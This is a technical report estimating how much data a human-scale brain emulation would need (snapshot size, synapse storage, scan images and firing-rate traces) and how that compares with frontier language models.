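# Data volume and analysis cost of a human-scale brain emulation compared with frontier language models

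## What is being counted in a brain and in a language model

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain that reproduces the brain's internal causal steps at some chosen level of detail. Nobody has made one of a human brain. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report that followed a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It proposed scanning a brain's structure in fine detail, building a software model from the scan, and running that model on hardware big enough to hold it. The word "emulation" comes from computer science, where an emulator lets one machine run another machine's programs by imitating its low-level functions. The report distinguishes emulation, which mimics the process inside a system, from simulation, which mimics the outward results of that process.

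Sandberg and Bostrom also give a strict definition of emulation. Write x(t) for the state of the original system at time t, I for its input and O(t) for its output. The state changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a second rule g gives the output, O(t) = g(x(t)). Another system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F and f are also the same rule, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A brain model would probably fail even the simulation test, because circuits of as few as three neurons can behave chaotically, and in a chaotic system small starting differences grow until the two runs no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer test, in which the model's errors stay below the brain's own noise, so that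 the model behaves as the original brain might have. This also limits the precision the emulation needs, since a voltage doesn't have to be stored more finely than the noise in it. They allow a single byte, or 256 distinct values, for most state variables (the numbers that change as the emulation runs).

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate this distinction with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can copy the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it has none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90 per cent of the original's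 neurons, and they treat faithfulness separately, as something to measure by comparing the model's predictions with the biological brain.

Schons argues in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a viable emulation needs a wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells and hormone-like signals, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with use. No existing model has all of these, even for small animals. He calls even the most advanced human-scale attempt, a 2024 run with 86 billion model neurons, "basic". The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project still being planned, with five years of data collection ahead and open questions about its feasibility. A digital twin is also a somewhat different target from an emulation. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* quotes Ruohan Zhang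 of the University of Warwick, who reserves the term for a model that represents one living person and keeps receiving measurements from that person's brain. An emulation built from a synapse-level scan would start from dead, sliced tissue and then run without further measurements from that brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that builders of a brain emulation would need a complete parts list and the local rules by which the parts affect each other, but very little understanding of what the parts achieve together. They concede that builders would need some understanding to decide which data matter and to test the result. If they are right, the first human emulation could run correctly while remaining largely unexplained, as language models do, and analysing it would take further work.

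### The parts of each system

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Each neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites, and these signals raise or lower the voltage across its outer membrane. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief all-or-nothing electrical pulse that travels down an output fibre called the axon. At a synapse, the junction with another cell, the spike typically releases a chemical that raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage. The size of this change depends on the strength of the synapse, which shifts within milliseconds after recent use and over hours or days with learning. The number of synapses is much less certain than the number of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues give 8,000 to 30,000 for a mammalian neuron, while Schons describes 600 as five to ten times too few for a human one, which implies 3,000 to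 6,000. The highest of these figures gives a total for the brain ten times larger than the lowest does (own arithmetic).

A language model is far more regular than a brain. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of several thousand numbers for each. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from the lists of earlier tokens, multiplies the result by large tables of fixed numbers, and adds the product to the list. Those fixed numbers are the model's parameters. The numbers it computes along the way, which differ for every token and every text, are its activations. The model uses the last token's final list to calculate a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the parameters over an enormous quantity of text until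 these predictions are good, and the parameters then stay fixed. Neuroscientists also use the word "parameter" for the constants of a model neuron, such as its threshold, and calling those "fixed properties" avoids confusion.

Pairing parameters with synaptic strengths, and activations with the momentary states of neurons, is useful for rough comparisons of size. The pairing fails in at least one important way, because synaptic strengths change while a brain is in use, but a language model's parameters stay fixed while it runs. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that an emulation with fixed synaptic strengths would resemble a severely confused person with anterograde amnesia, the inability to form lasting new memories. A language model carries information over from earlier in a conversation only through the text and the activations computed from it.

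### How much detail to represent

The lowest level of a language model is obvious because its program defines every number in it. Nobody knows which level of a brain is the lowest relevant one, so every estimate of its size starts by assuming an answer.

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven possible levels of detail, adapted from a list that the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at their workshop. At the first level, the model consists of abstract modules for processing information, as in older artificial intelligence. The second level represents brain regions and the connections between them, and the third represents populations of neurons, each with an average activity. The fourth is the first to represent individual neurons, with their spikes and synapses. The fifth adds ion channels (the pores through which charged atoms cross the membrane), currents, and voltages that differ from one part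 of the neuron to another. The sixth to ninth levels add, in order, the concentrations of small molecules, proteins and gene activity, the states of protein complexes, and the locations of those complexes in the cell. The tenth level follows single molecules, and the eleventh includes quantum interactions. At more detailed levels, a modeller needs less insight into each element but far more data about where all the elements are. Sandberg and Bostrom's storage estimates grow by a factor of about six trillion between the population level and the single-molecule level (own arithmetic).

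Emulation at any level above the lowest depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. For example, an engineer can predict what a computer will calculate from its logic operations alone, without following the currents in its transistors, because small variations in the currents do not alter the logic. Turbulent fluids cannot be simplified in this way. If brains are like turbulent fluids, only the lowest level would be enough, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that this would make emulation infeasible. An informal poll at the 2007 workshop favoured levels four to six, though two participants thought that coarser models might be enough, and two thought that early emulations might have to include protein complexes. The poll is weak evidence, but nothing has replaced it, and Zanichelli and colleagues still treat the necessary level as an open empirical question.

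Most large-scale modelling falls between the point neuron and the compartment model. A point neuron has no spatial parts. The most common form, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, has one state variable, which represents voltage. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage, and it drifts back towards rest. When it reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets. Simulating one millisecond takes around 5 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe ion channels explicitly, need at least four state variables and about 1,200 FLOP per millisecond. A compartment model divides the neuron into connected segments and gives each its own voltage and often its own channels, so activity in one dendrite can differ from activity in the next.

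Zanichelli and colleagues use two cases, integrate-and-fire point neurons and Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments, and say that these bracket many current efforts. They stress that models can be more detailed than the second case. Sandberg and Bostrom's rule of thumb is roughly one compartment per synapse, or about 10,000 per neuron. Two models that are both called "a compartment model of the brain" can therefore differ in size by a factor of 2,000 (own arithmetic).

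### Four quantities that go by the name of brain data

Even once the level of detail is agreed, "the brain's data" can mean several things. Sandberg and Bostrom's appendix lists older estimates of the brain's memory capacity. John von Neumann's 1958 estimate of 10^20 bits counts every nerve impulse in a lifetime. Landauer's 1986 estimate of 1.5 × 10^9 bits covers what a person learns and retains, based on psychological experiments. Fiala's 2007 estimate of 2 × 10^16 bits covers the structure of the wiring. The largest exceeds the smallest by almost eleven orders of magnitude, but the three do not contradict each other because they measure different things.

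This report measures data in petabytes, exabytes and zettabytes. A petabyte is 10^15 bytes. At the daily rate given by Zanichelli and colleagues, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts generates a petabyte of new data in two and a half days. An exabyte is a thousand petabytes, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the capacity of a large commercial data centre at up to several exabytes. A zettabyte is a thousand exabytes, and they cite an estimate of about 16 zettabytes for all the digital storage in the world in 2025.

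The largest figure in popular accounts is usually the size of the microscope images. To map a brain at the level of synapses, researchers fix the tissue chemically, cut or expand it, and image it in cubes called voxels. A human brain has a volume of 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres. If each voxel is 10 nanometres on a side, that is 1 to 1.4 × 10^21 voxels. At two bytes each, the images fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, between an eighth and a sixth of the world's storage on the estimate above (own arithmetic). Zanichelli and colleagues cite a compression method that shrinks such images 128-fold without harming the later reconstruction. Software traces the neurons and synapses in the images, and the emulation uses only the result when it runs.

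The images also lack some of the information needed for the emulation. For example, "silent" synapses lack the receptors that would let them respond normally, but they look like any other synapse under an electron microscope. A language model has no counterpart to these images, because its developers already have an exact copy of every parameter. Training text comes closest, since it is raw material for making the model, but it does not depict the finished network.

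A working emulation would hold a snapshot, which is all the data needed to restart it from one instant. The snapshot consists of the wiring, the fixed properties of each part and the current value of every state variable. At the level of spiking neurons, Sandberg and Bostrom allow eight bytes for each connection, four to record what it connects and four for its changing state. At eight bytes per connection, the images are about 250,000 to 350,000 times larger than the snapshot (own arithmetic), though a snapshot at the level of single molecules would be much larger than the images.

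For a language model, the counterpart is the parameter file together with the tokens processed so far. The software can recompute any activation from these, although in practice it keeps some from earlier tokens in memory to save time. The match is fairly close, except that the brain snapshot needs more storage for wiring. A neuron may connect to any of thousands of others in no regular pattern, so the snapshot has to list each neuron's partners. In a language model, a parameter's position in its table determines which numbers it links, so storing the wiring takes almost no space.

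An activity trace is a record of how chosen variables change while the system runs. Its size depends on which variables are recorded, how often, and for how long, none of which the snapshot determines. For the same minute of the same emulation, recording the voltage of every compartment at every time step produces far more data than recording only spike times. Biologists have little choice about what they record. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons individually and simultaneously, and the usual optical method takes between 1 and 30 readings a second, too slow to catch individual spikes in many types of neuron. An emulator could save any variable it computes, or it could save no trace and, if a question came up later, rerun the same minute from a snapshot with the same inputs and random numbers. The direct counterpart in a language model is saved activations,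 which researchers can likewise either store or recompute.

The computing needed to run the model is a rate, measured in FLOP per second, and it can't be worked out from the size of the snapshot. Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce a formula for programs that update every neuron at fixed time steps. The computing needed for one simulated second is c_U·N/dt + c_P·F·N·p, where N is the number of neurons, dt the time step, F the average number of spikes per neuron per second, p the number of synapses per neuron, c_U the computing needed for one update and c_P the computing needed to deliver one spike. With a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, one spike a second and 10,000 synapses, each neuron requires 10,000 updates and 10,000 deliveries every second (own arithmetic). Halving the time step doubles the number of updates but doesn't change the size of the snapshot. Moving from spiking neurons to compartment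 models raises Sandberg and Bostrom's storage estimate by a quarter and their computing estimate by a factor of 10,000.

Running a language model uses the same kinds of chips as running an emulation, and the computation is measured in the same unit. Each token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter in use. However, an emulation's computation is counted per second of simulated life and a language model's per token, and nothing in either system determines how many tokens correspond to one second.

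## How large a snapshot of a human brain would be

The size of a snapshot can be estimated by multiplying the number of parts of each kind by the bytes each part needs, then adding up the results. In a snapshot of neurons and synapses, the synapses account for nearly all of the data. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on the discussion forum LessWrong, allows 1,000 bits for each neuron's own properties, such as its firing threshold and the density of its ion channels. That comes to about 11 terabytes for 86 billion neurons. The memo allows about 2 petabytes (2,000 terabytes) for synapses, roughly 200 times as much (own arithmetic). The estimate therefore depends mostly on how many synapses a brain has and how many bytes each one takes, and both numbers are uncertain.

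### Counting neurons and synapses

The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from Azevedo and colleagues (2009). They used a method called the isotropic fractionator, breaking brain tissue down into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, staining the nuclei that came from neurons, and counting them in small samples. *Bringing Anatomical Information into Neuronal Network Models* (2020) also describes the optical fractionator, in which a researcher focuses a microscope through intact tissue and counts cells in randomly placed boxes. Both methods extrapolate from a sample, and Azevedo and colleagues had only four brains, all from men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, compares several studies and argues that nobody can properly justify the figure. He puts the number between 61 and 99 billion.

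Counts of neurons in the cerebral cortex alone vary by about as much. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Within each study, the highest individual count was at least double the lowest.

By itself, this disagreement has little effect on storage. Going from 61 to 99 billion neurons lengthens the number that identifies each neuron from 36 to 37 bits (own arithmetic). The neuron count has a large effect only when someone estimates the number of synapses by multiplying the neuron count by an average number of synapses per neuron, as in many published estimates.

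Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the human brain has 100 to 1,000 trillion (10^14 to 10^15) synapses. They give a more precise figure for the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, of 164 trillion, plus or minus 17 per cent. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so each has roughly 10,000 synapses on average. That average is a poor guide to the rest of the brain, where most neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, tiny cells that receive only a handful of inputs each. Applying it to all 86 billion neurons would give 860 trillion synapses, close to the top of the range (own arithmetic).

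The LessWrong memo uses 170 trillion synapses for the whole brain, or about 2,000 per neuron. This is probably a little low, because it leaves only 6 trillion for everything outside the neocortex. Researchers at Harvard and Google found about 150 million synapses in a cubic millimetre of human cortex that they reconstructed from microscope images. As a rough check, a brain of 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres with the same density would have 150 to 210 trillion (own arithmetic). This estimate is inflated by counting white matter as cortex, since white matter is mostly long-distance axons and has few synapses, but software can also miss synapses in the images, which would make the estimate too low. Even so, 10^15 synapses looks more like an upper limit than a typical value.

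Some of the spread comes only from different conventions for counting synapses. *On human nanoscale synaptome*, which estimates the storage needed to record the shapes of all human synapses, multiplies the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, then halves the result because each synapse belongs to two neurons. This is correct if the average includes both the synapses where a neuron receives signals and those where it sends them, but if it includes only one kind, halving omits half the synapses.

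### The 2008 storage table

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated storage for nine of their eleven levels of detail. The totals below are theirs, converted from terabytes.

| Level of detail | Items in the snapshot | Bytes per item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | perhaps 100 to 1,000 modules | unknown | no estimate |
| 2. Brain regions | 10^5 regions, 10^7 connections | 3 (tentative) | 30 megabytes |
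| 3. Neuron populations | 10^8 populations, 10^13 connections | 5 | 50 terabytes |
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10^11 neurons, 10^15 connections | 8 | 8 petabytes |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments with 10 state variables each | 1 | 10 petabytes |
| 6. Small molecules | 10^16 compartments with 100 substances each | 1 | 1 exabyte |
| 7. Proteins | 10^16 compartments with 1,000 substances each | 1 | 10 exabytes |
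| 8. States of protein complexes | 10^16 compartments with 1,000 proteins in 10 states | 1 | 100 exabytes |
| 9. Locations of complexes | 10^16 compartments with 1,000 substances in 100 states or locations | 1 | 1 zettabyte |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 31 | 310,000 zettabytes |
| 11. Quantum | about 10^26 atoms, or fewer molecules | quantum bits | no estimate |

The fourth row uses the highest plausible synapse count. With 170 trillion synapses at the same 8 bytes each, the total falls to 1.4 petabytes (own arithmetic). The fifth row counts only state variables, but a compartment model must also store which neuron connects to which compartment. Adding the fourth row's 4 bytes of wiring for each of 10^15 synapses raises the total from 10 to 14 petabytes (own arithmetic). Sandberg and Bostrom call the figures order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable".

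From the sixth row on, the totals rise steeply because the model stores a separate list of substances for every small piece of every neuron. The lists grow from 100 substances to 1,000, and then each substance gets several states or locations. The single-molecule level replaces these lists of concentrations with a record for each molecule, which uses 2 bytes for its type, 14 for its position, 14 for its velocity and 1 for its state. A snapshot at this level would take about 19,000 times the world's estimated digital storage in 2025 (own arithmetic). No foreseeable hardware could hold it, whereas a neuron-level snapshot would fit in an ordinary data centre.

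Zanichelli and colleagues quote a much wider range of storage requirements from the 2008 work, 5 × 10^15 to 1.12 × 10^28 bits (625 terabytes to 1.4 million zettabytes). The upper figure exceeds even the single-molecule row of the storage table. Both figures come from the appendix of older capacity estimates, not from that table. They are the first and last memory figures in the appendix, not the smallest and largest. One entry there, at 10^8432 bits, exceeds the physical limit on the information that matter can hold.

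The last row of the appendix describes an ordinary compartment model with an assumed 10^11 neurons, 10^4 compartments per neuron and 14 one-byte numbers per compartment. Their product is 1.4 × 10^16 bytes, which is 14 petabytes or 1.12 × 10^17 bits (own arithmetic). The appendix prints the exponent of the figure in bits as 28 instead of 17. The discrepancy is a factor of exactly 10^11, so Sandberg and Bostrom most likely multiplied by the number of neurons twice. They multiplied by it only once for the computing figure in the same row.

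The first row also looks wrong, though by much less. It assumes 10^10 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, a 34-bit identity number, and 8-bit values for dynamic state, weight and delay. Even if every synapse needs all of these, 58 bits in total, the product is about 6 × 10^14 bits, roughly a tenth of the printed figure (own arithmetic). The corrected last row, 14 petabytes, agrees well with the 10 petabytes that the main table gives for electrophysiology. The molecular rows still leave real uncertainty about storage, but the figure of 1.12 × 10^28 bits does not add to it, because it appears to be an arithmetic error.

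### How many bytes one synapse takes

The largest item in a synapse's record is usually the identity of the neuron it connects to. Distinguishing 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, because 36 bits allow only 68.7 billion different numbers. Sandberg and Bostrom use 4 bytes, or 32 bits, which can distinguish only 4.3 billion neurons, about one-twentieth of the total (own arithmetic).

Four bytes can still be enough with relative addressing. The software divides the brain into regions of up to 4.3 billion neurons, groups each neuron's connections by target region, and names the region once per group. Each connection then needs only the target's number within its region. Recording the sending neuron takes almost no space, since its connections can be listed together under its identifier. Fiala's 2007 estimate uses neither of these savings and comes to 16 bytes per synapse: 36 bits for the sending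 neuron, 36 for the receiving one, 48 for the synapse's own identity and 8 for its state.

Neurons often connect to the same partner more than once, so the software could also group synapses by partner. It would store each partner's name once, followed by the properties of each synapse with that partner. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a single pair can share 60 or more synapses, and a neuron with 10,000 synapses may have only a few thousand distinct partners.

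The other properties depend on what the emulation has to do. If the model neurons have compartments, the record must also say where on the receiving neuron the synapse sits. It needs a strength, and a delay for the time a spike takes to arrive. Changes in strength need further variables. A common model of short-term change, named after Tsodyks and Markram, gives each synapse a pool of resources that runs down with use and then recovers. It can do this with one variable for what remains of the pool and another for the share that each spike uses. Models of long-term change may track the calcium that enters at a synapse and how far a recent change has become permanent. A fairly full record might look like this (own arithmetic):

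| Property | Assumption | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving neuron | one of 86 billion, without relative addressing | 37 |
| Position on that neuron | one of 10,000 compartments | 14 |
| Strength | 256 levels | 8 |
| Delay | up to 25.6 milliseconds, in steps of 0.1 | 8 |
| Short-term change | two variables of one byte each | 16 |
| Long-term change | two variables of one byte each | 16 |
| Total | | 99 |

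At 99 bits (about 12.4 bytes) per synapse, the snapshot is 1.2 petabytes for 10^14 synapses, 2.1 petabytes for 170 trillion and 12.4 petabytes for 10^15. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* also estimates about 2 petabytes, using 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses. The agreement is partly luck, because the memo's 100 bits cover connectivity, strength, type and position on the dendrite, with no separate variables listed for change over time.

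Emulation software may well use four-byte numbers where one byte would do, because they are convenient for calculation. If the strength and the four variables for change each take four bytes, a synapse needs about 28 bytes and the 170-trillion-synapse snapshot grows to 4.8 petabytes (own arithmetic). The number of synapses is still more uncertain than the storage each one needs.

Eight bits for a synapse's strength is more than the evidence requires. The usual figure is 4.7 bits, from Bartol and colleagues (2015), who measured synapses in electron-microscope images of a small piece of rat hippocampus, a region important for memory. They compared pairs of synapses that the same axon had formed on the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair had received the same spikes and shared a dendrite, so learning should have given them the same strength. Their sizes were nearly equal, while sizes across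 the whole sample varied by a factor of about 60. That range has room for about 26 sizes that differ by more than the mismatch within a pair, and the base-2 logarithm of 26 is 4.7. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) later analysed such measurements with information theory and found 24 distinguishable sizes and 4.1 to 4.6 bits.

The method assumes that a synapse's size is a good measure of its strength. Zanichelli and colleagues cite Holler and colleagues (2021), who combined electrical recordings with electron microscopy in mouse cortex and found that size reliably predicted strength. Applying Bartol and colleagues' result to every synapse in a human brain is a bigger step, since they had only a handful of synapse pairs from one region of a rat's brain.

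*Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) estimates how much information synaptic strengths can hold by multiplying 86 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses per neuron and 4.7 bits per synapse. The result is 2.8 × 10^15 bits, or about 350 terabytes. This figure does not include which neurons the synapses connect. Storing a 37-bit address for each synapse would take almost eight times as much space as storing the strengths (own arithmetic).

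### How far the wiring could be compressed

Storing each neuron's partners as a list of 37-bit addresses takes more space than necessary, even if the wiring is random. The order of the list carries no information, so the software only has to record which set of partners each neuron has. There are N!/(k!(N−k)!) possible sets of k partners among N neurons. When k is much smaller than N, identifying one of these sets takes about log2(eN/k) bits per partner, where e is about 2.72. With 86 billion neurons and 2,000 partners each, this is 27 bits instead of 37 (own arithmetic).

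Real wiring is far from random because an axon can only form a synapse with a dendrite that passes close to it. A record of the neurons' shapes therefore rules out almost every possible partner. If an axon forms a synapse at one in five of the places where it could, recording whether each place is used takes 0.72 bits, or 3.6 bits per actual synapse (own arithmetic). Sandberg and Bostrom cite published estimates of 3 to 5 bits per synapse from geometrical arguments. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* estimates 5 to 10 bits per synapse for the wiring and synapse strengths together.

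At 5 to 10 bits each, 170 trillion synapses would fit in roughly 110 to 210 terabytes (own arithmetic), a tenth or less of the uncompressed snapshot. The actual saving would be smaller, because the compressed file must also describe the branches of every axon and dendrite and store the variables for recent change. The branches would add only a little data per synapse, though, because each one serves many synapses. Such a file would suit an archive better than a running emulation, because every time a neuron fired, the computer would have to work out its partners from the branch shapes again or else keep the uncompressed lists in memory.

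Growth rules could replace wiring data only as far as they make individual connections predictable. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters with four possible values each, which is 6.2 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. That is too little to specify trillions of synapses one by one, so the genome must supply general rules, such as which types of cell tend to connect, and leave the details to chance and experience. If, under such a rule, two types of cell connect in half of all possible cases, the software still needs one bit for each possible connection, however well scientists understand the rule.

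A program could instead discard the details and generate new ones from the rules. This might produce a working brain of the same general kind, but it would be a different person's brain. Learning adjusts the strengths of whatever connections a brain has, including those formed by chance, so the old strengths would be meaningless if the program replaced a neuron's random partners with different ones. The file therefore has to keep the chance details, even if they didn't matter before the brain learned anything.

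Individual memories are probably the hardest part to remove from the file, though they may not be the largest. Landauer's estimate of what a person learns and retains, 1.5 × 10^9 bits, is less than 200 megabytes, about a ten-millionth of the 2-petabyte snapshot (own arithmetic). (*Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* attributes 10^13 to 10^14 bits to Landauer, but this doesn't fit his assumption of two bits for each waking second.) If someone could find those 200 megabytes and store them separately, the rest might compress very well. But in theoretical models of associative memory, each memory changes many synapses, which also take part in other memories. Sandberg and Bostrom report that such models store slightly less than one bit per synapse, and that models fitted to Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, reach about a quarter of a bit. So even if the learned content is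 small, it may be spread across nearly every synaptic strength in the file, and nobody could separate it without knowing how the brain encodes it.

The LessWrong memo suggests that engineers could infer some of a brain's wiring from the person's genome or from scans of other people, but it presumes that "a vast amount" of the wiring reflects experience and has to come from the person's own synapses. This is plausible, but nobody has compared complete wiring diagrams of two human brains, so the shared part could be large or small. Until someone can show which details are dispensable, the safe course is to keep all of them, which would take a few petabytes.

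### The scan images and why they need not be kept

The images that supply the wiring take up far more space. Imaging the cubic millimetre of human cortex that contained 150 million synapses produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A brain of 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres is 1 to 1.4 million times larger, so scanning all of it at the same resolution would produce 1.4 to 2 zettabytes (own arithmetic). Schons cites a projection of about 500 petabytes for a mouse brain, which is roughly 500 cubic millimetres. Scaling this by volume gives 1 to 1.4 zettabytes for a human brain (own arithmetic). Sandberg and Bostrom list an older estimate of one zettabyte for compressed images with voxels of 50 by 2.5 by 2.5 nanometres. These estimates are all somewhat below the 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for uncompressed images with 10-nanometre voxels.

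In the cortex sample, the images take up about 9 megabytes per synapse, compared with 12.4 bytes in the snapshot. The wiring of the whole sample would fit in less than 2 gigabytes (own arithmetic). The images are so large because a microscope has to record everything in the tissue at a resolution fine enough for the thinnest fibres. Most voxels show the inside of a cell or membrane without a synapse. Software uses these voxels only to trace the branches.

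Labelling molecules widens the gap in size between the raw scan and the snapshot. Because electron microscopes reveal little about a synapse's receptors, some researchers attach coloured labels to particular proteins and record each colour separately. Zanichelli and colleagues consider scans with 30 colours, which produce 30 times as much data as scans with one. At two bytes per voxel for each colour, a whole brain would produce about 72 zettabytes, more than four times the world's estimated storage in 2025 (own arithmetic). Storing 30 labels in the snapshot, with 16 levels each, would add only 15 bytes per synapse, or about 2.6 petabytes for 170 trillion synapses (own arithmetic).

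A scanning facility would therefore need to reduce the data as they arrive. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that imaging a brain in one colour over a year would produce about 600 terabits a second, and that compression could reduce this to about 5 terabits. They compare the task with that at CERN, the European physics laboratory, where particle detectors can generate around a petabyte of raw data a second and filters reduce it to 50 terabytes before storage.

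Nobody knows which data from early brain scans can be discarded, whereas physicists can discard most of their data because they know which collisions are uninteresting. Zanichelli and colleagues advise keeping enough image data to show structures as small as the vesicles that hold a synapse's chemical signals. People also need the images to correct errors in the reconstruction, such as one neuron split into two or two neurons merged into one. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex, people had proofread only about 100 of some 16,000 neurons by 2025. The brain no longer exists after scanning, so a detail that turned out to matter later could come only from the stored images.

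Keeping the images would be expensive but possible. The 128-fold compression that Zanichelli and colleagues cite would shrink the 1.4 to 2 zettabytes to 11 to 15 exabytes, and backups would double or triple that. At a cloud price of about 20 dollars per terabyte per month, a single copy would cost 2.6 to 3.7 billion dollars a year, compared with roughly half a million dollars for a 2-petabyte snapshot (own arithmetic). Once an emulation had passed its tests and its builders knew which details it needed, they could delete the images without affecting how it ran.

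## How much data a running emulation would produce each second

Once an emulation is running, its state variables change thousands of times a second, and its operators have to decide which values to save. If they sample at regular intervals, the activity trace grows at this rate:

bytes per second = variables recorded × samples per second × bytes per sample

Spikes need less space than this formula suggests, because a neuron is silent most of the time and software can record just the times when it fires. The data rate is then the number of neurons, times the average number of spikes per neuron per second, times the number of bytes per spike. Nobody has directly measured that average firing rate for a human brain.

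### How often neurons fire

The brain's energy supply limits the average firing rate. Each spike lets ions flow across the membrane, and the cell then uses energy to pump them back. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) calculates how many spikes the human cortex has enough energy to produce. The cortex uses about 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, every minute, and ion pumps account for half of that. Most of the pumps' share, 1.3 × 10^21 molecules, only maintains the resting voltages of neurons and the glial cells around them. About 3.9 × 10^20 molecules remain for spikes, and the pumps use 2.2 × 10^9 molecules per spike. With 19 billion cortical neurons, that allows an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or about one every six seconds.

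The energy left for spikes is a small difference between two larger numbers, so it is sensitive to errors in either. If resting energy use were 10 per cent lower, the sustainable firing rate would rise by a third (own arithmetic). When Lennie set several assumptions at once to values that reduce the energy used per spike, the rate rose to 0.94 spikes per second. On his best estimates, an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. One of his inputs, the amount of sodium that enters a neuron during a spike, now looks too high. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) cites measurements in which a cortical neuron's spike let in only 24 per cent more sodium than the theoretical minimum. Earlier budgets had assumed 300 per cent more, a figure from the squid giant axon. With this correction,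 Lennie's 0.16 becomes about 0.22 (own arithmetic).

Another figure in use, 4 spikes a second, comes from Attwell and Laughlin's *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001). They assumed this rate in their calculation for rodents, and the BioNumbers entry *ATP usage on signaling in rodents* quotes them as taking "the upper value of mean rate". Howarth and colleagues kept the same assumption. If spikes were more efficient, the same energy would support 6.8 a second, according to *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates*. Neither figure applies to humans, because Lennie estimates that a spike in human cortex uses 3.3 times as much energy as one in rat cortex, while human cortex uses glucose at a third of the rat's rate.

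Firing rates measured with electrodes in human brains are higher than the rate in Lennie's budget. *MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta* reports a median of 2.0 spikes a second across 1,854 recordings, some of which combined several cells. Regional medians ranged from 1.5 in the amygdala to 3.4 in the superior temporal gyrus. *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* reviews recordings from human cortex and gives 0.1 to 1.4 spikes a second as typical, but notes reports of 4 to 7.

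Electrodes tend to miss quiet neurons. Experimenters used to push a metal electrode through the cortex until they found a cell that was firing vigorously, according to *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* (Levenstein and Okun, 2022). They now insert probes without searching for active cells, but the software that separates one cell's spikes from another's still works poorly for cells that rarely fire. The least biased method is to place a glass pipette beside one cell at a time, whether or not the cell is active. From such recordings in mouse sensory cortex, Levenstein and Okun estimate that about 15 per cent of neurons fire less than once in 100 seconds and about 25 per cent fire more than ten times a second. The fast quarter alone would put the average above 2.5 spikes per second, and the curve they fitted implies about 7 (own arithmetic). So recording bias can't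 explain the whole gap between the firing rates measured with electrodes and those estimated from energy budgets, although the difference between mice and people may explain much of it.

In his 2020 review of the brain's computing power for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, Joseph Carlsmith gives most weight to the energy estimates and settles on 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron per second. The experts he consulted tended to use 1 to 10. He considers 100, which many older estimates assumed, too high. *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* divides up a power budget of 10 watts and gets an average of about 1 across the whole brain.

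### The cerebellum's many small cells

Most of this evidence concerns the cortex, which has less than a fifth of the brain's neurons. Most of the rest are granule cells in the cerebellum, so their firing rate largely determines the brain's average.

Energy use is a poor guide to that rate, because a small cell's spikes use little energy. In Howarth and colleagues' energy budget for the rat, raising the granule cells' rate from 3 to 6 spikes a second increases the signalling energy of the cerebellar cortex by only 17 per cent. The same problem affects AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans*, which extends Lennie's result to the whole brain and estimates an average of 0.29 spikes a second, and probably less than 1.82. It assumes that the energy needed for every neuron in a region to fire once is proportional to the region's volume. The result is an average weighted by volume, whereas the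 size of a spike list depends on the average over neurons. Because the cerebellum packs so many neurons into so little tissue, the two averages could differ a great deal.

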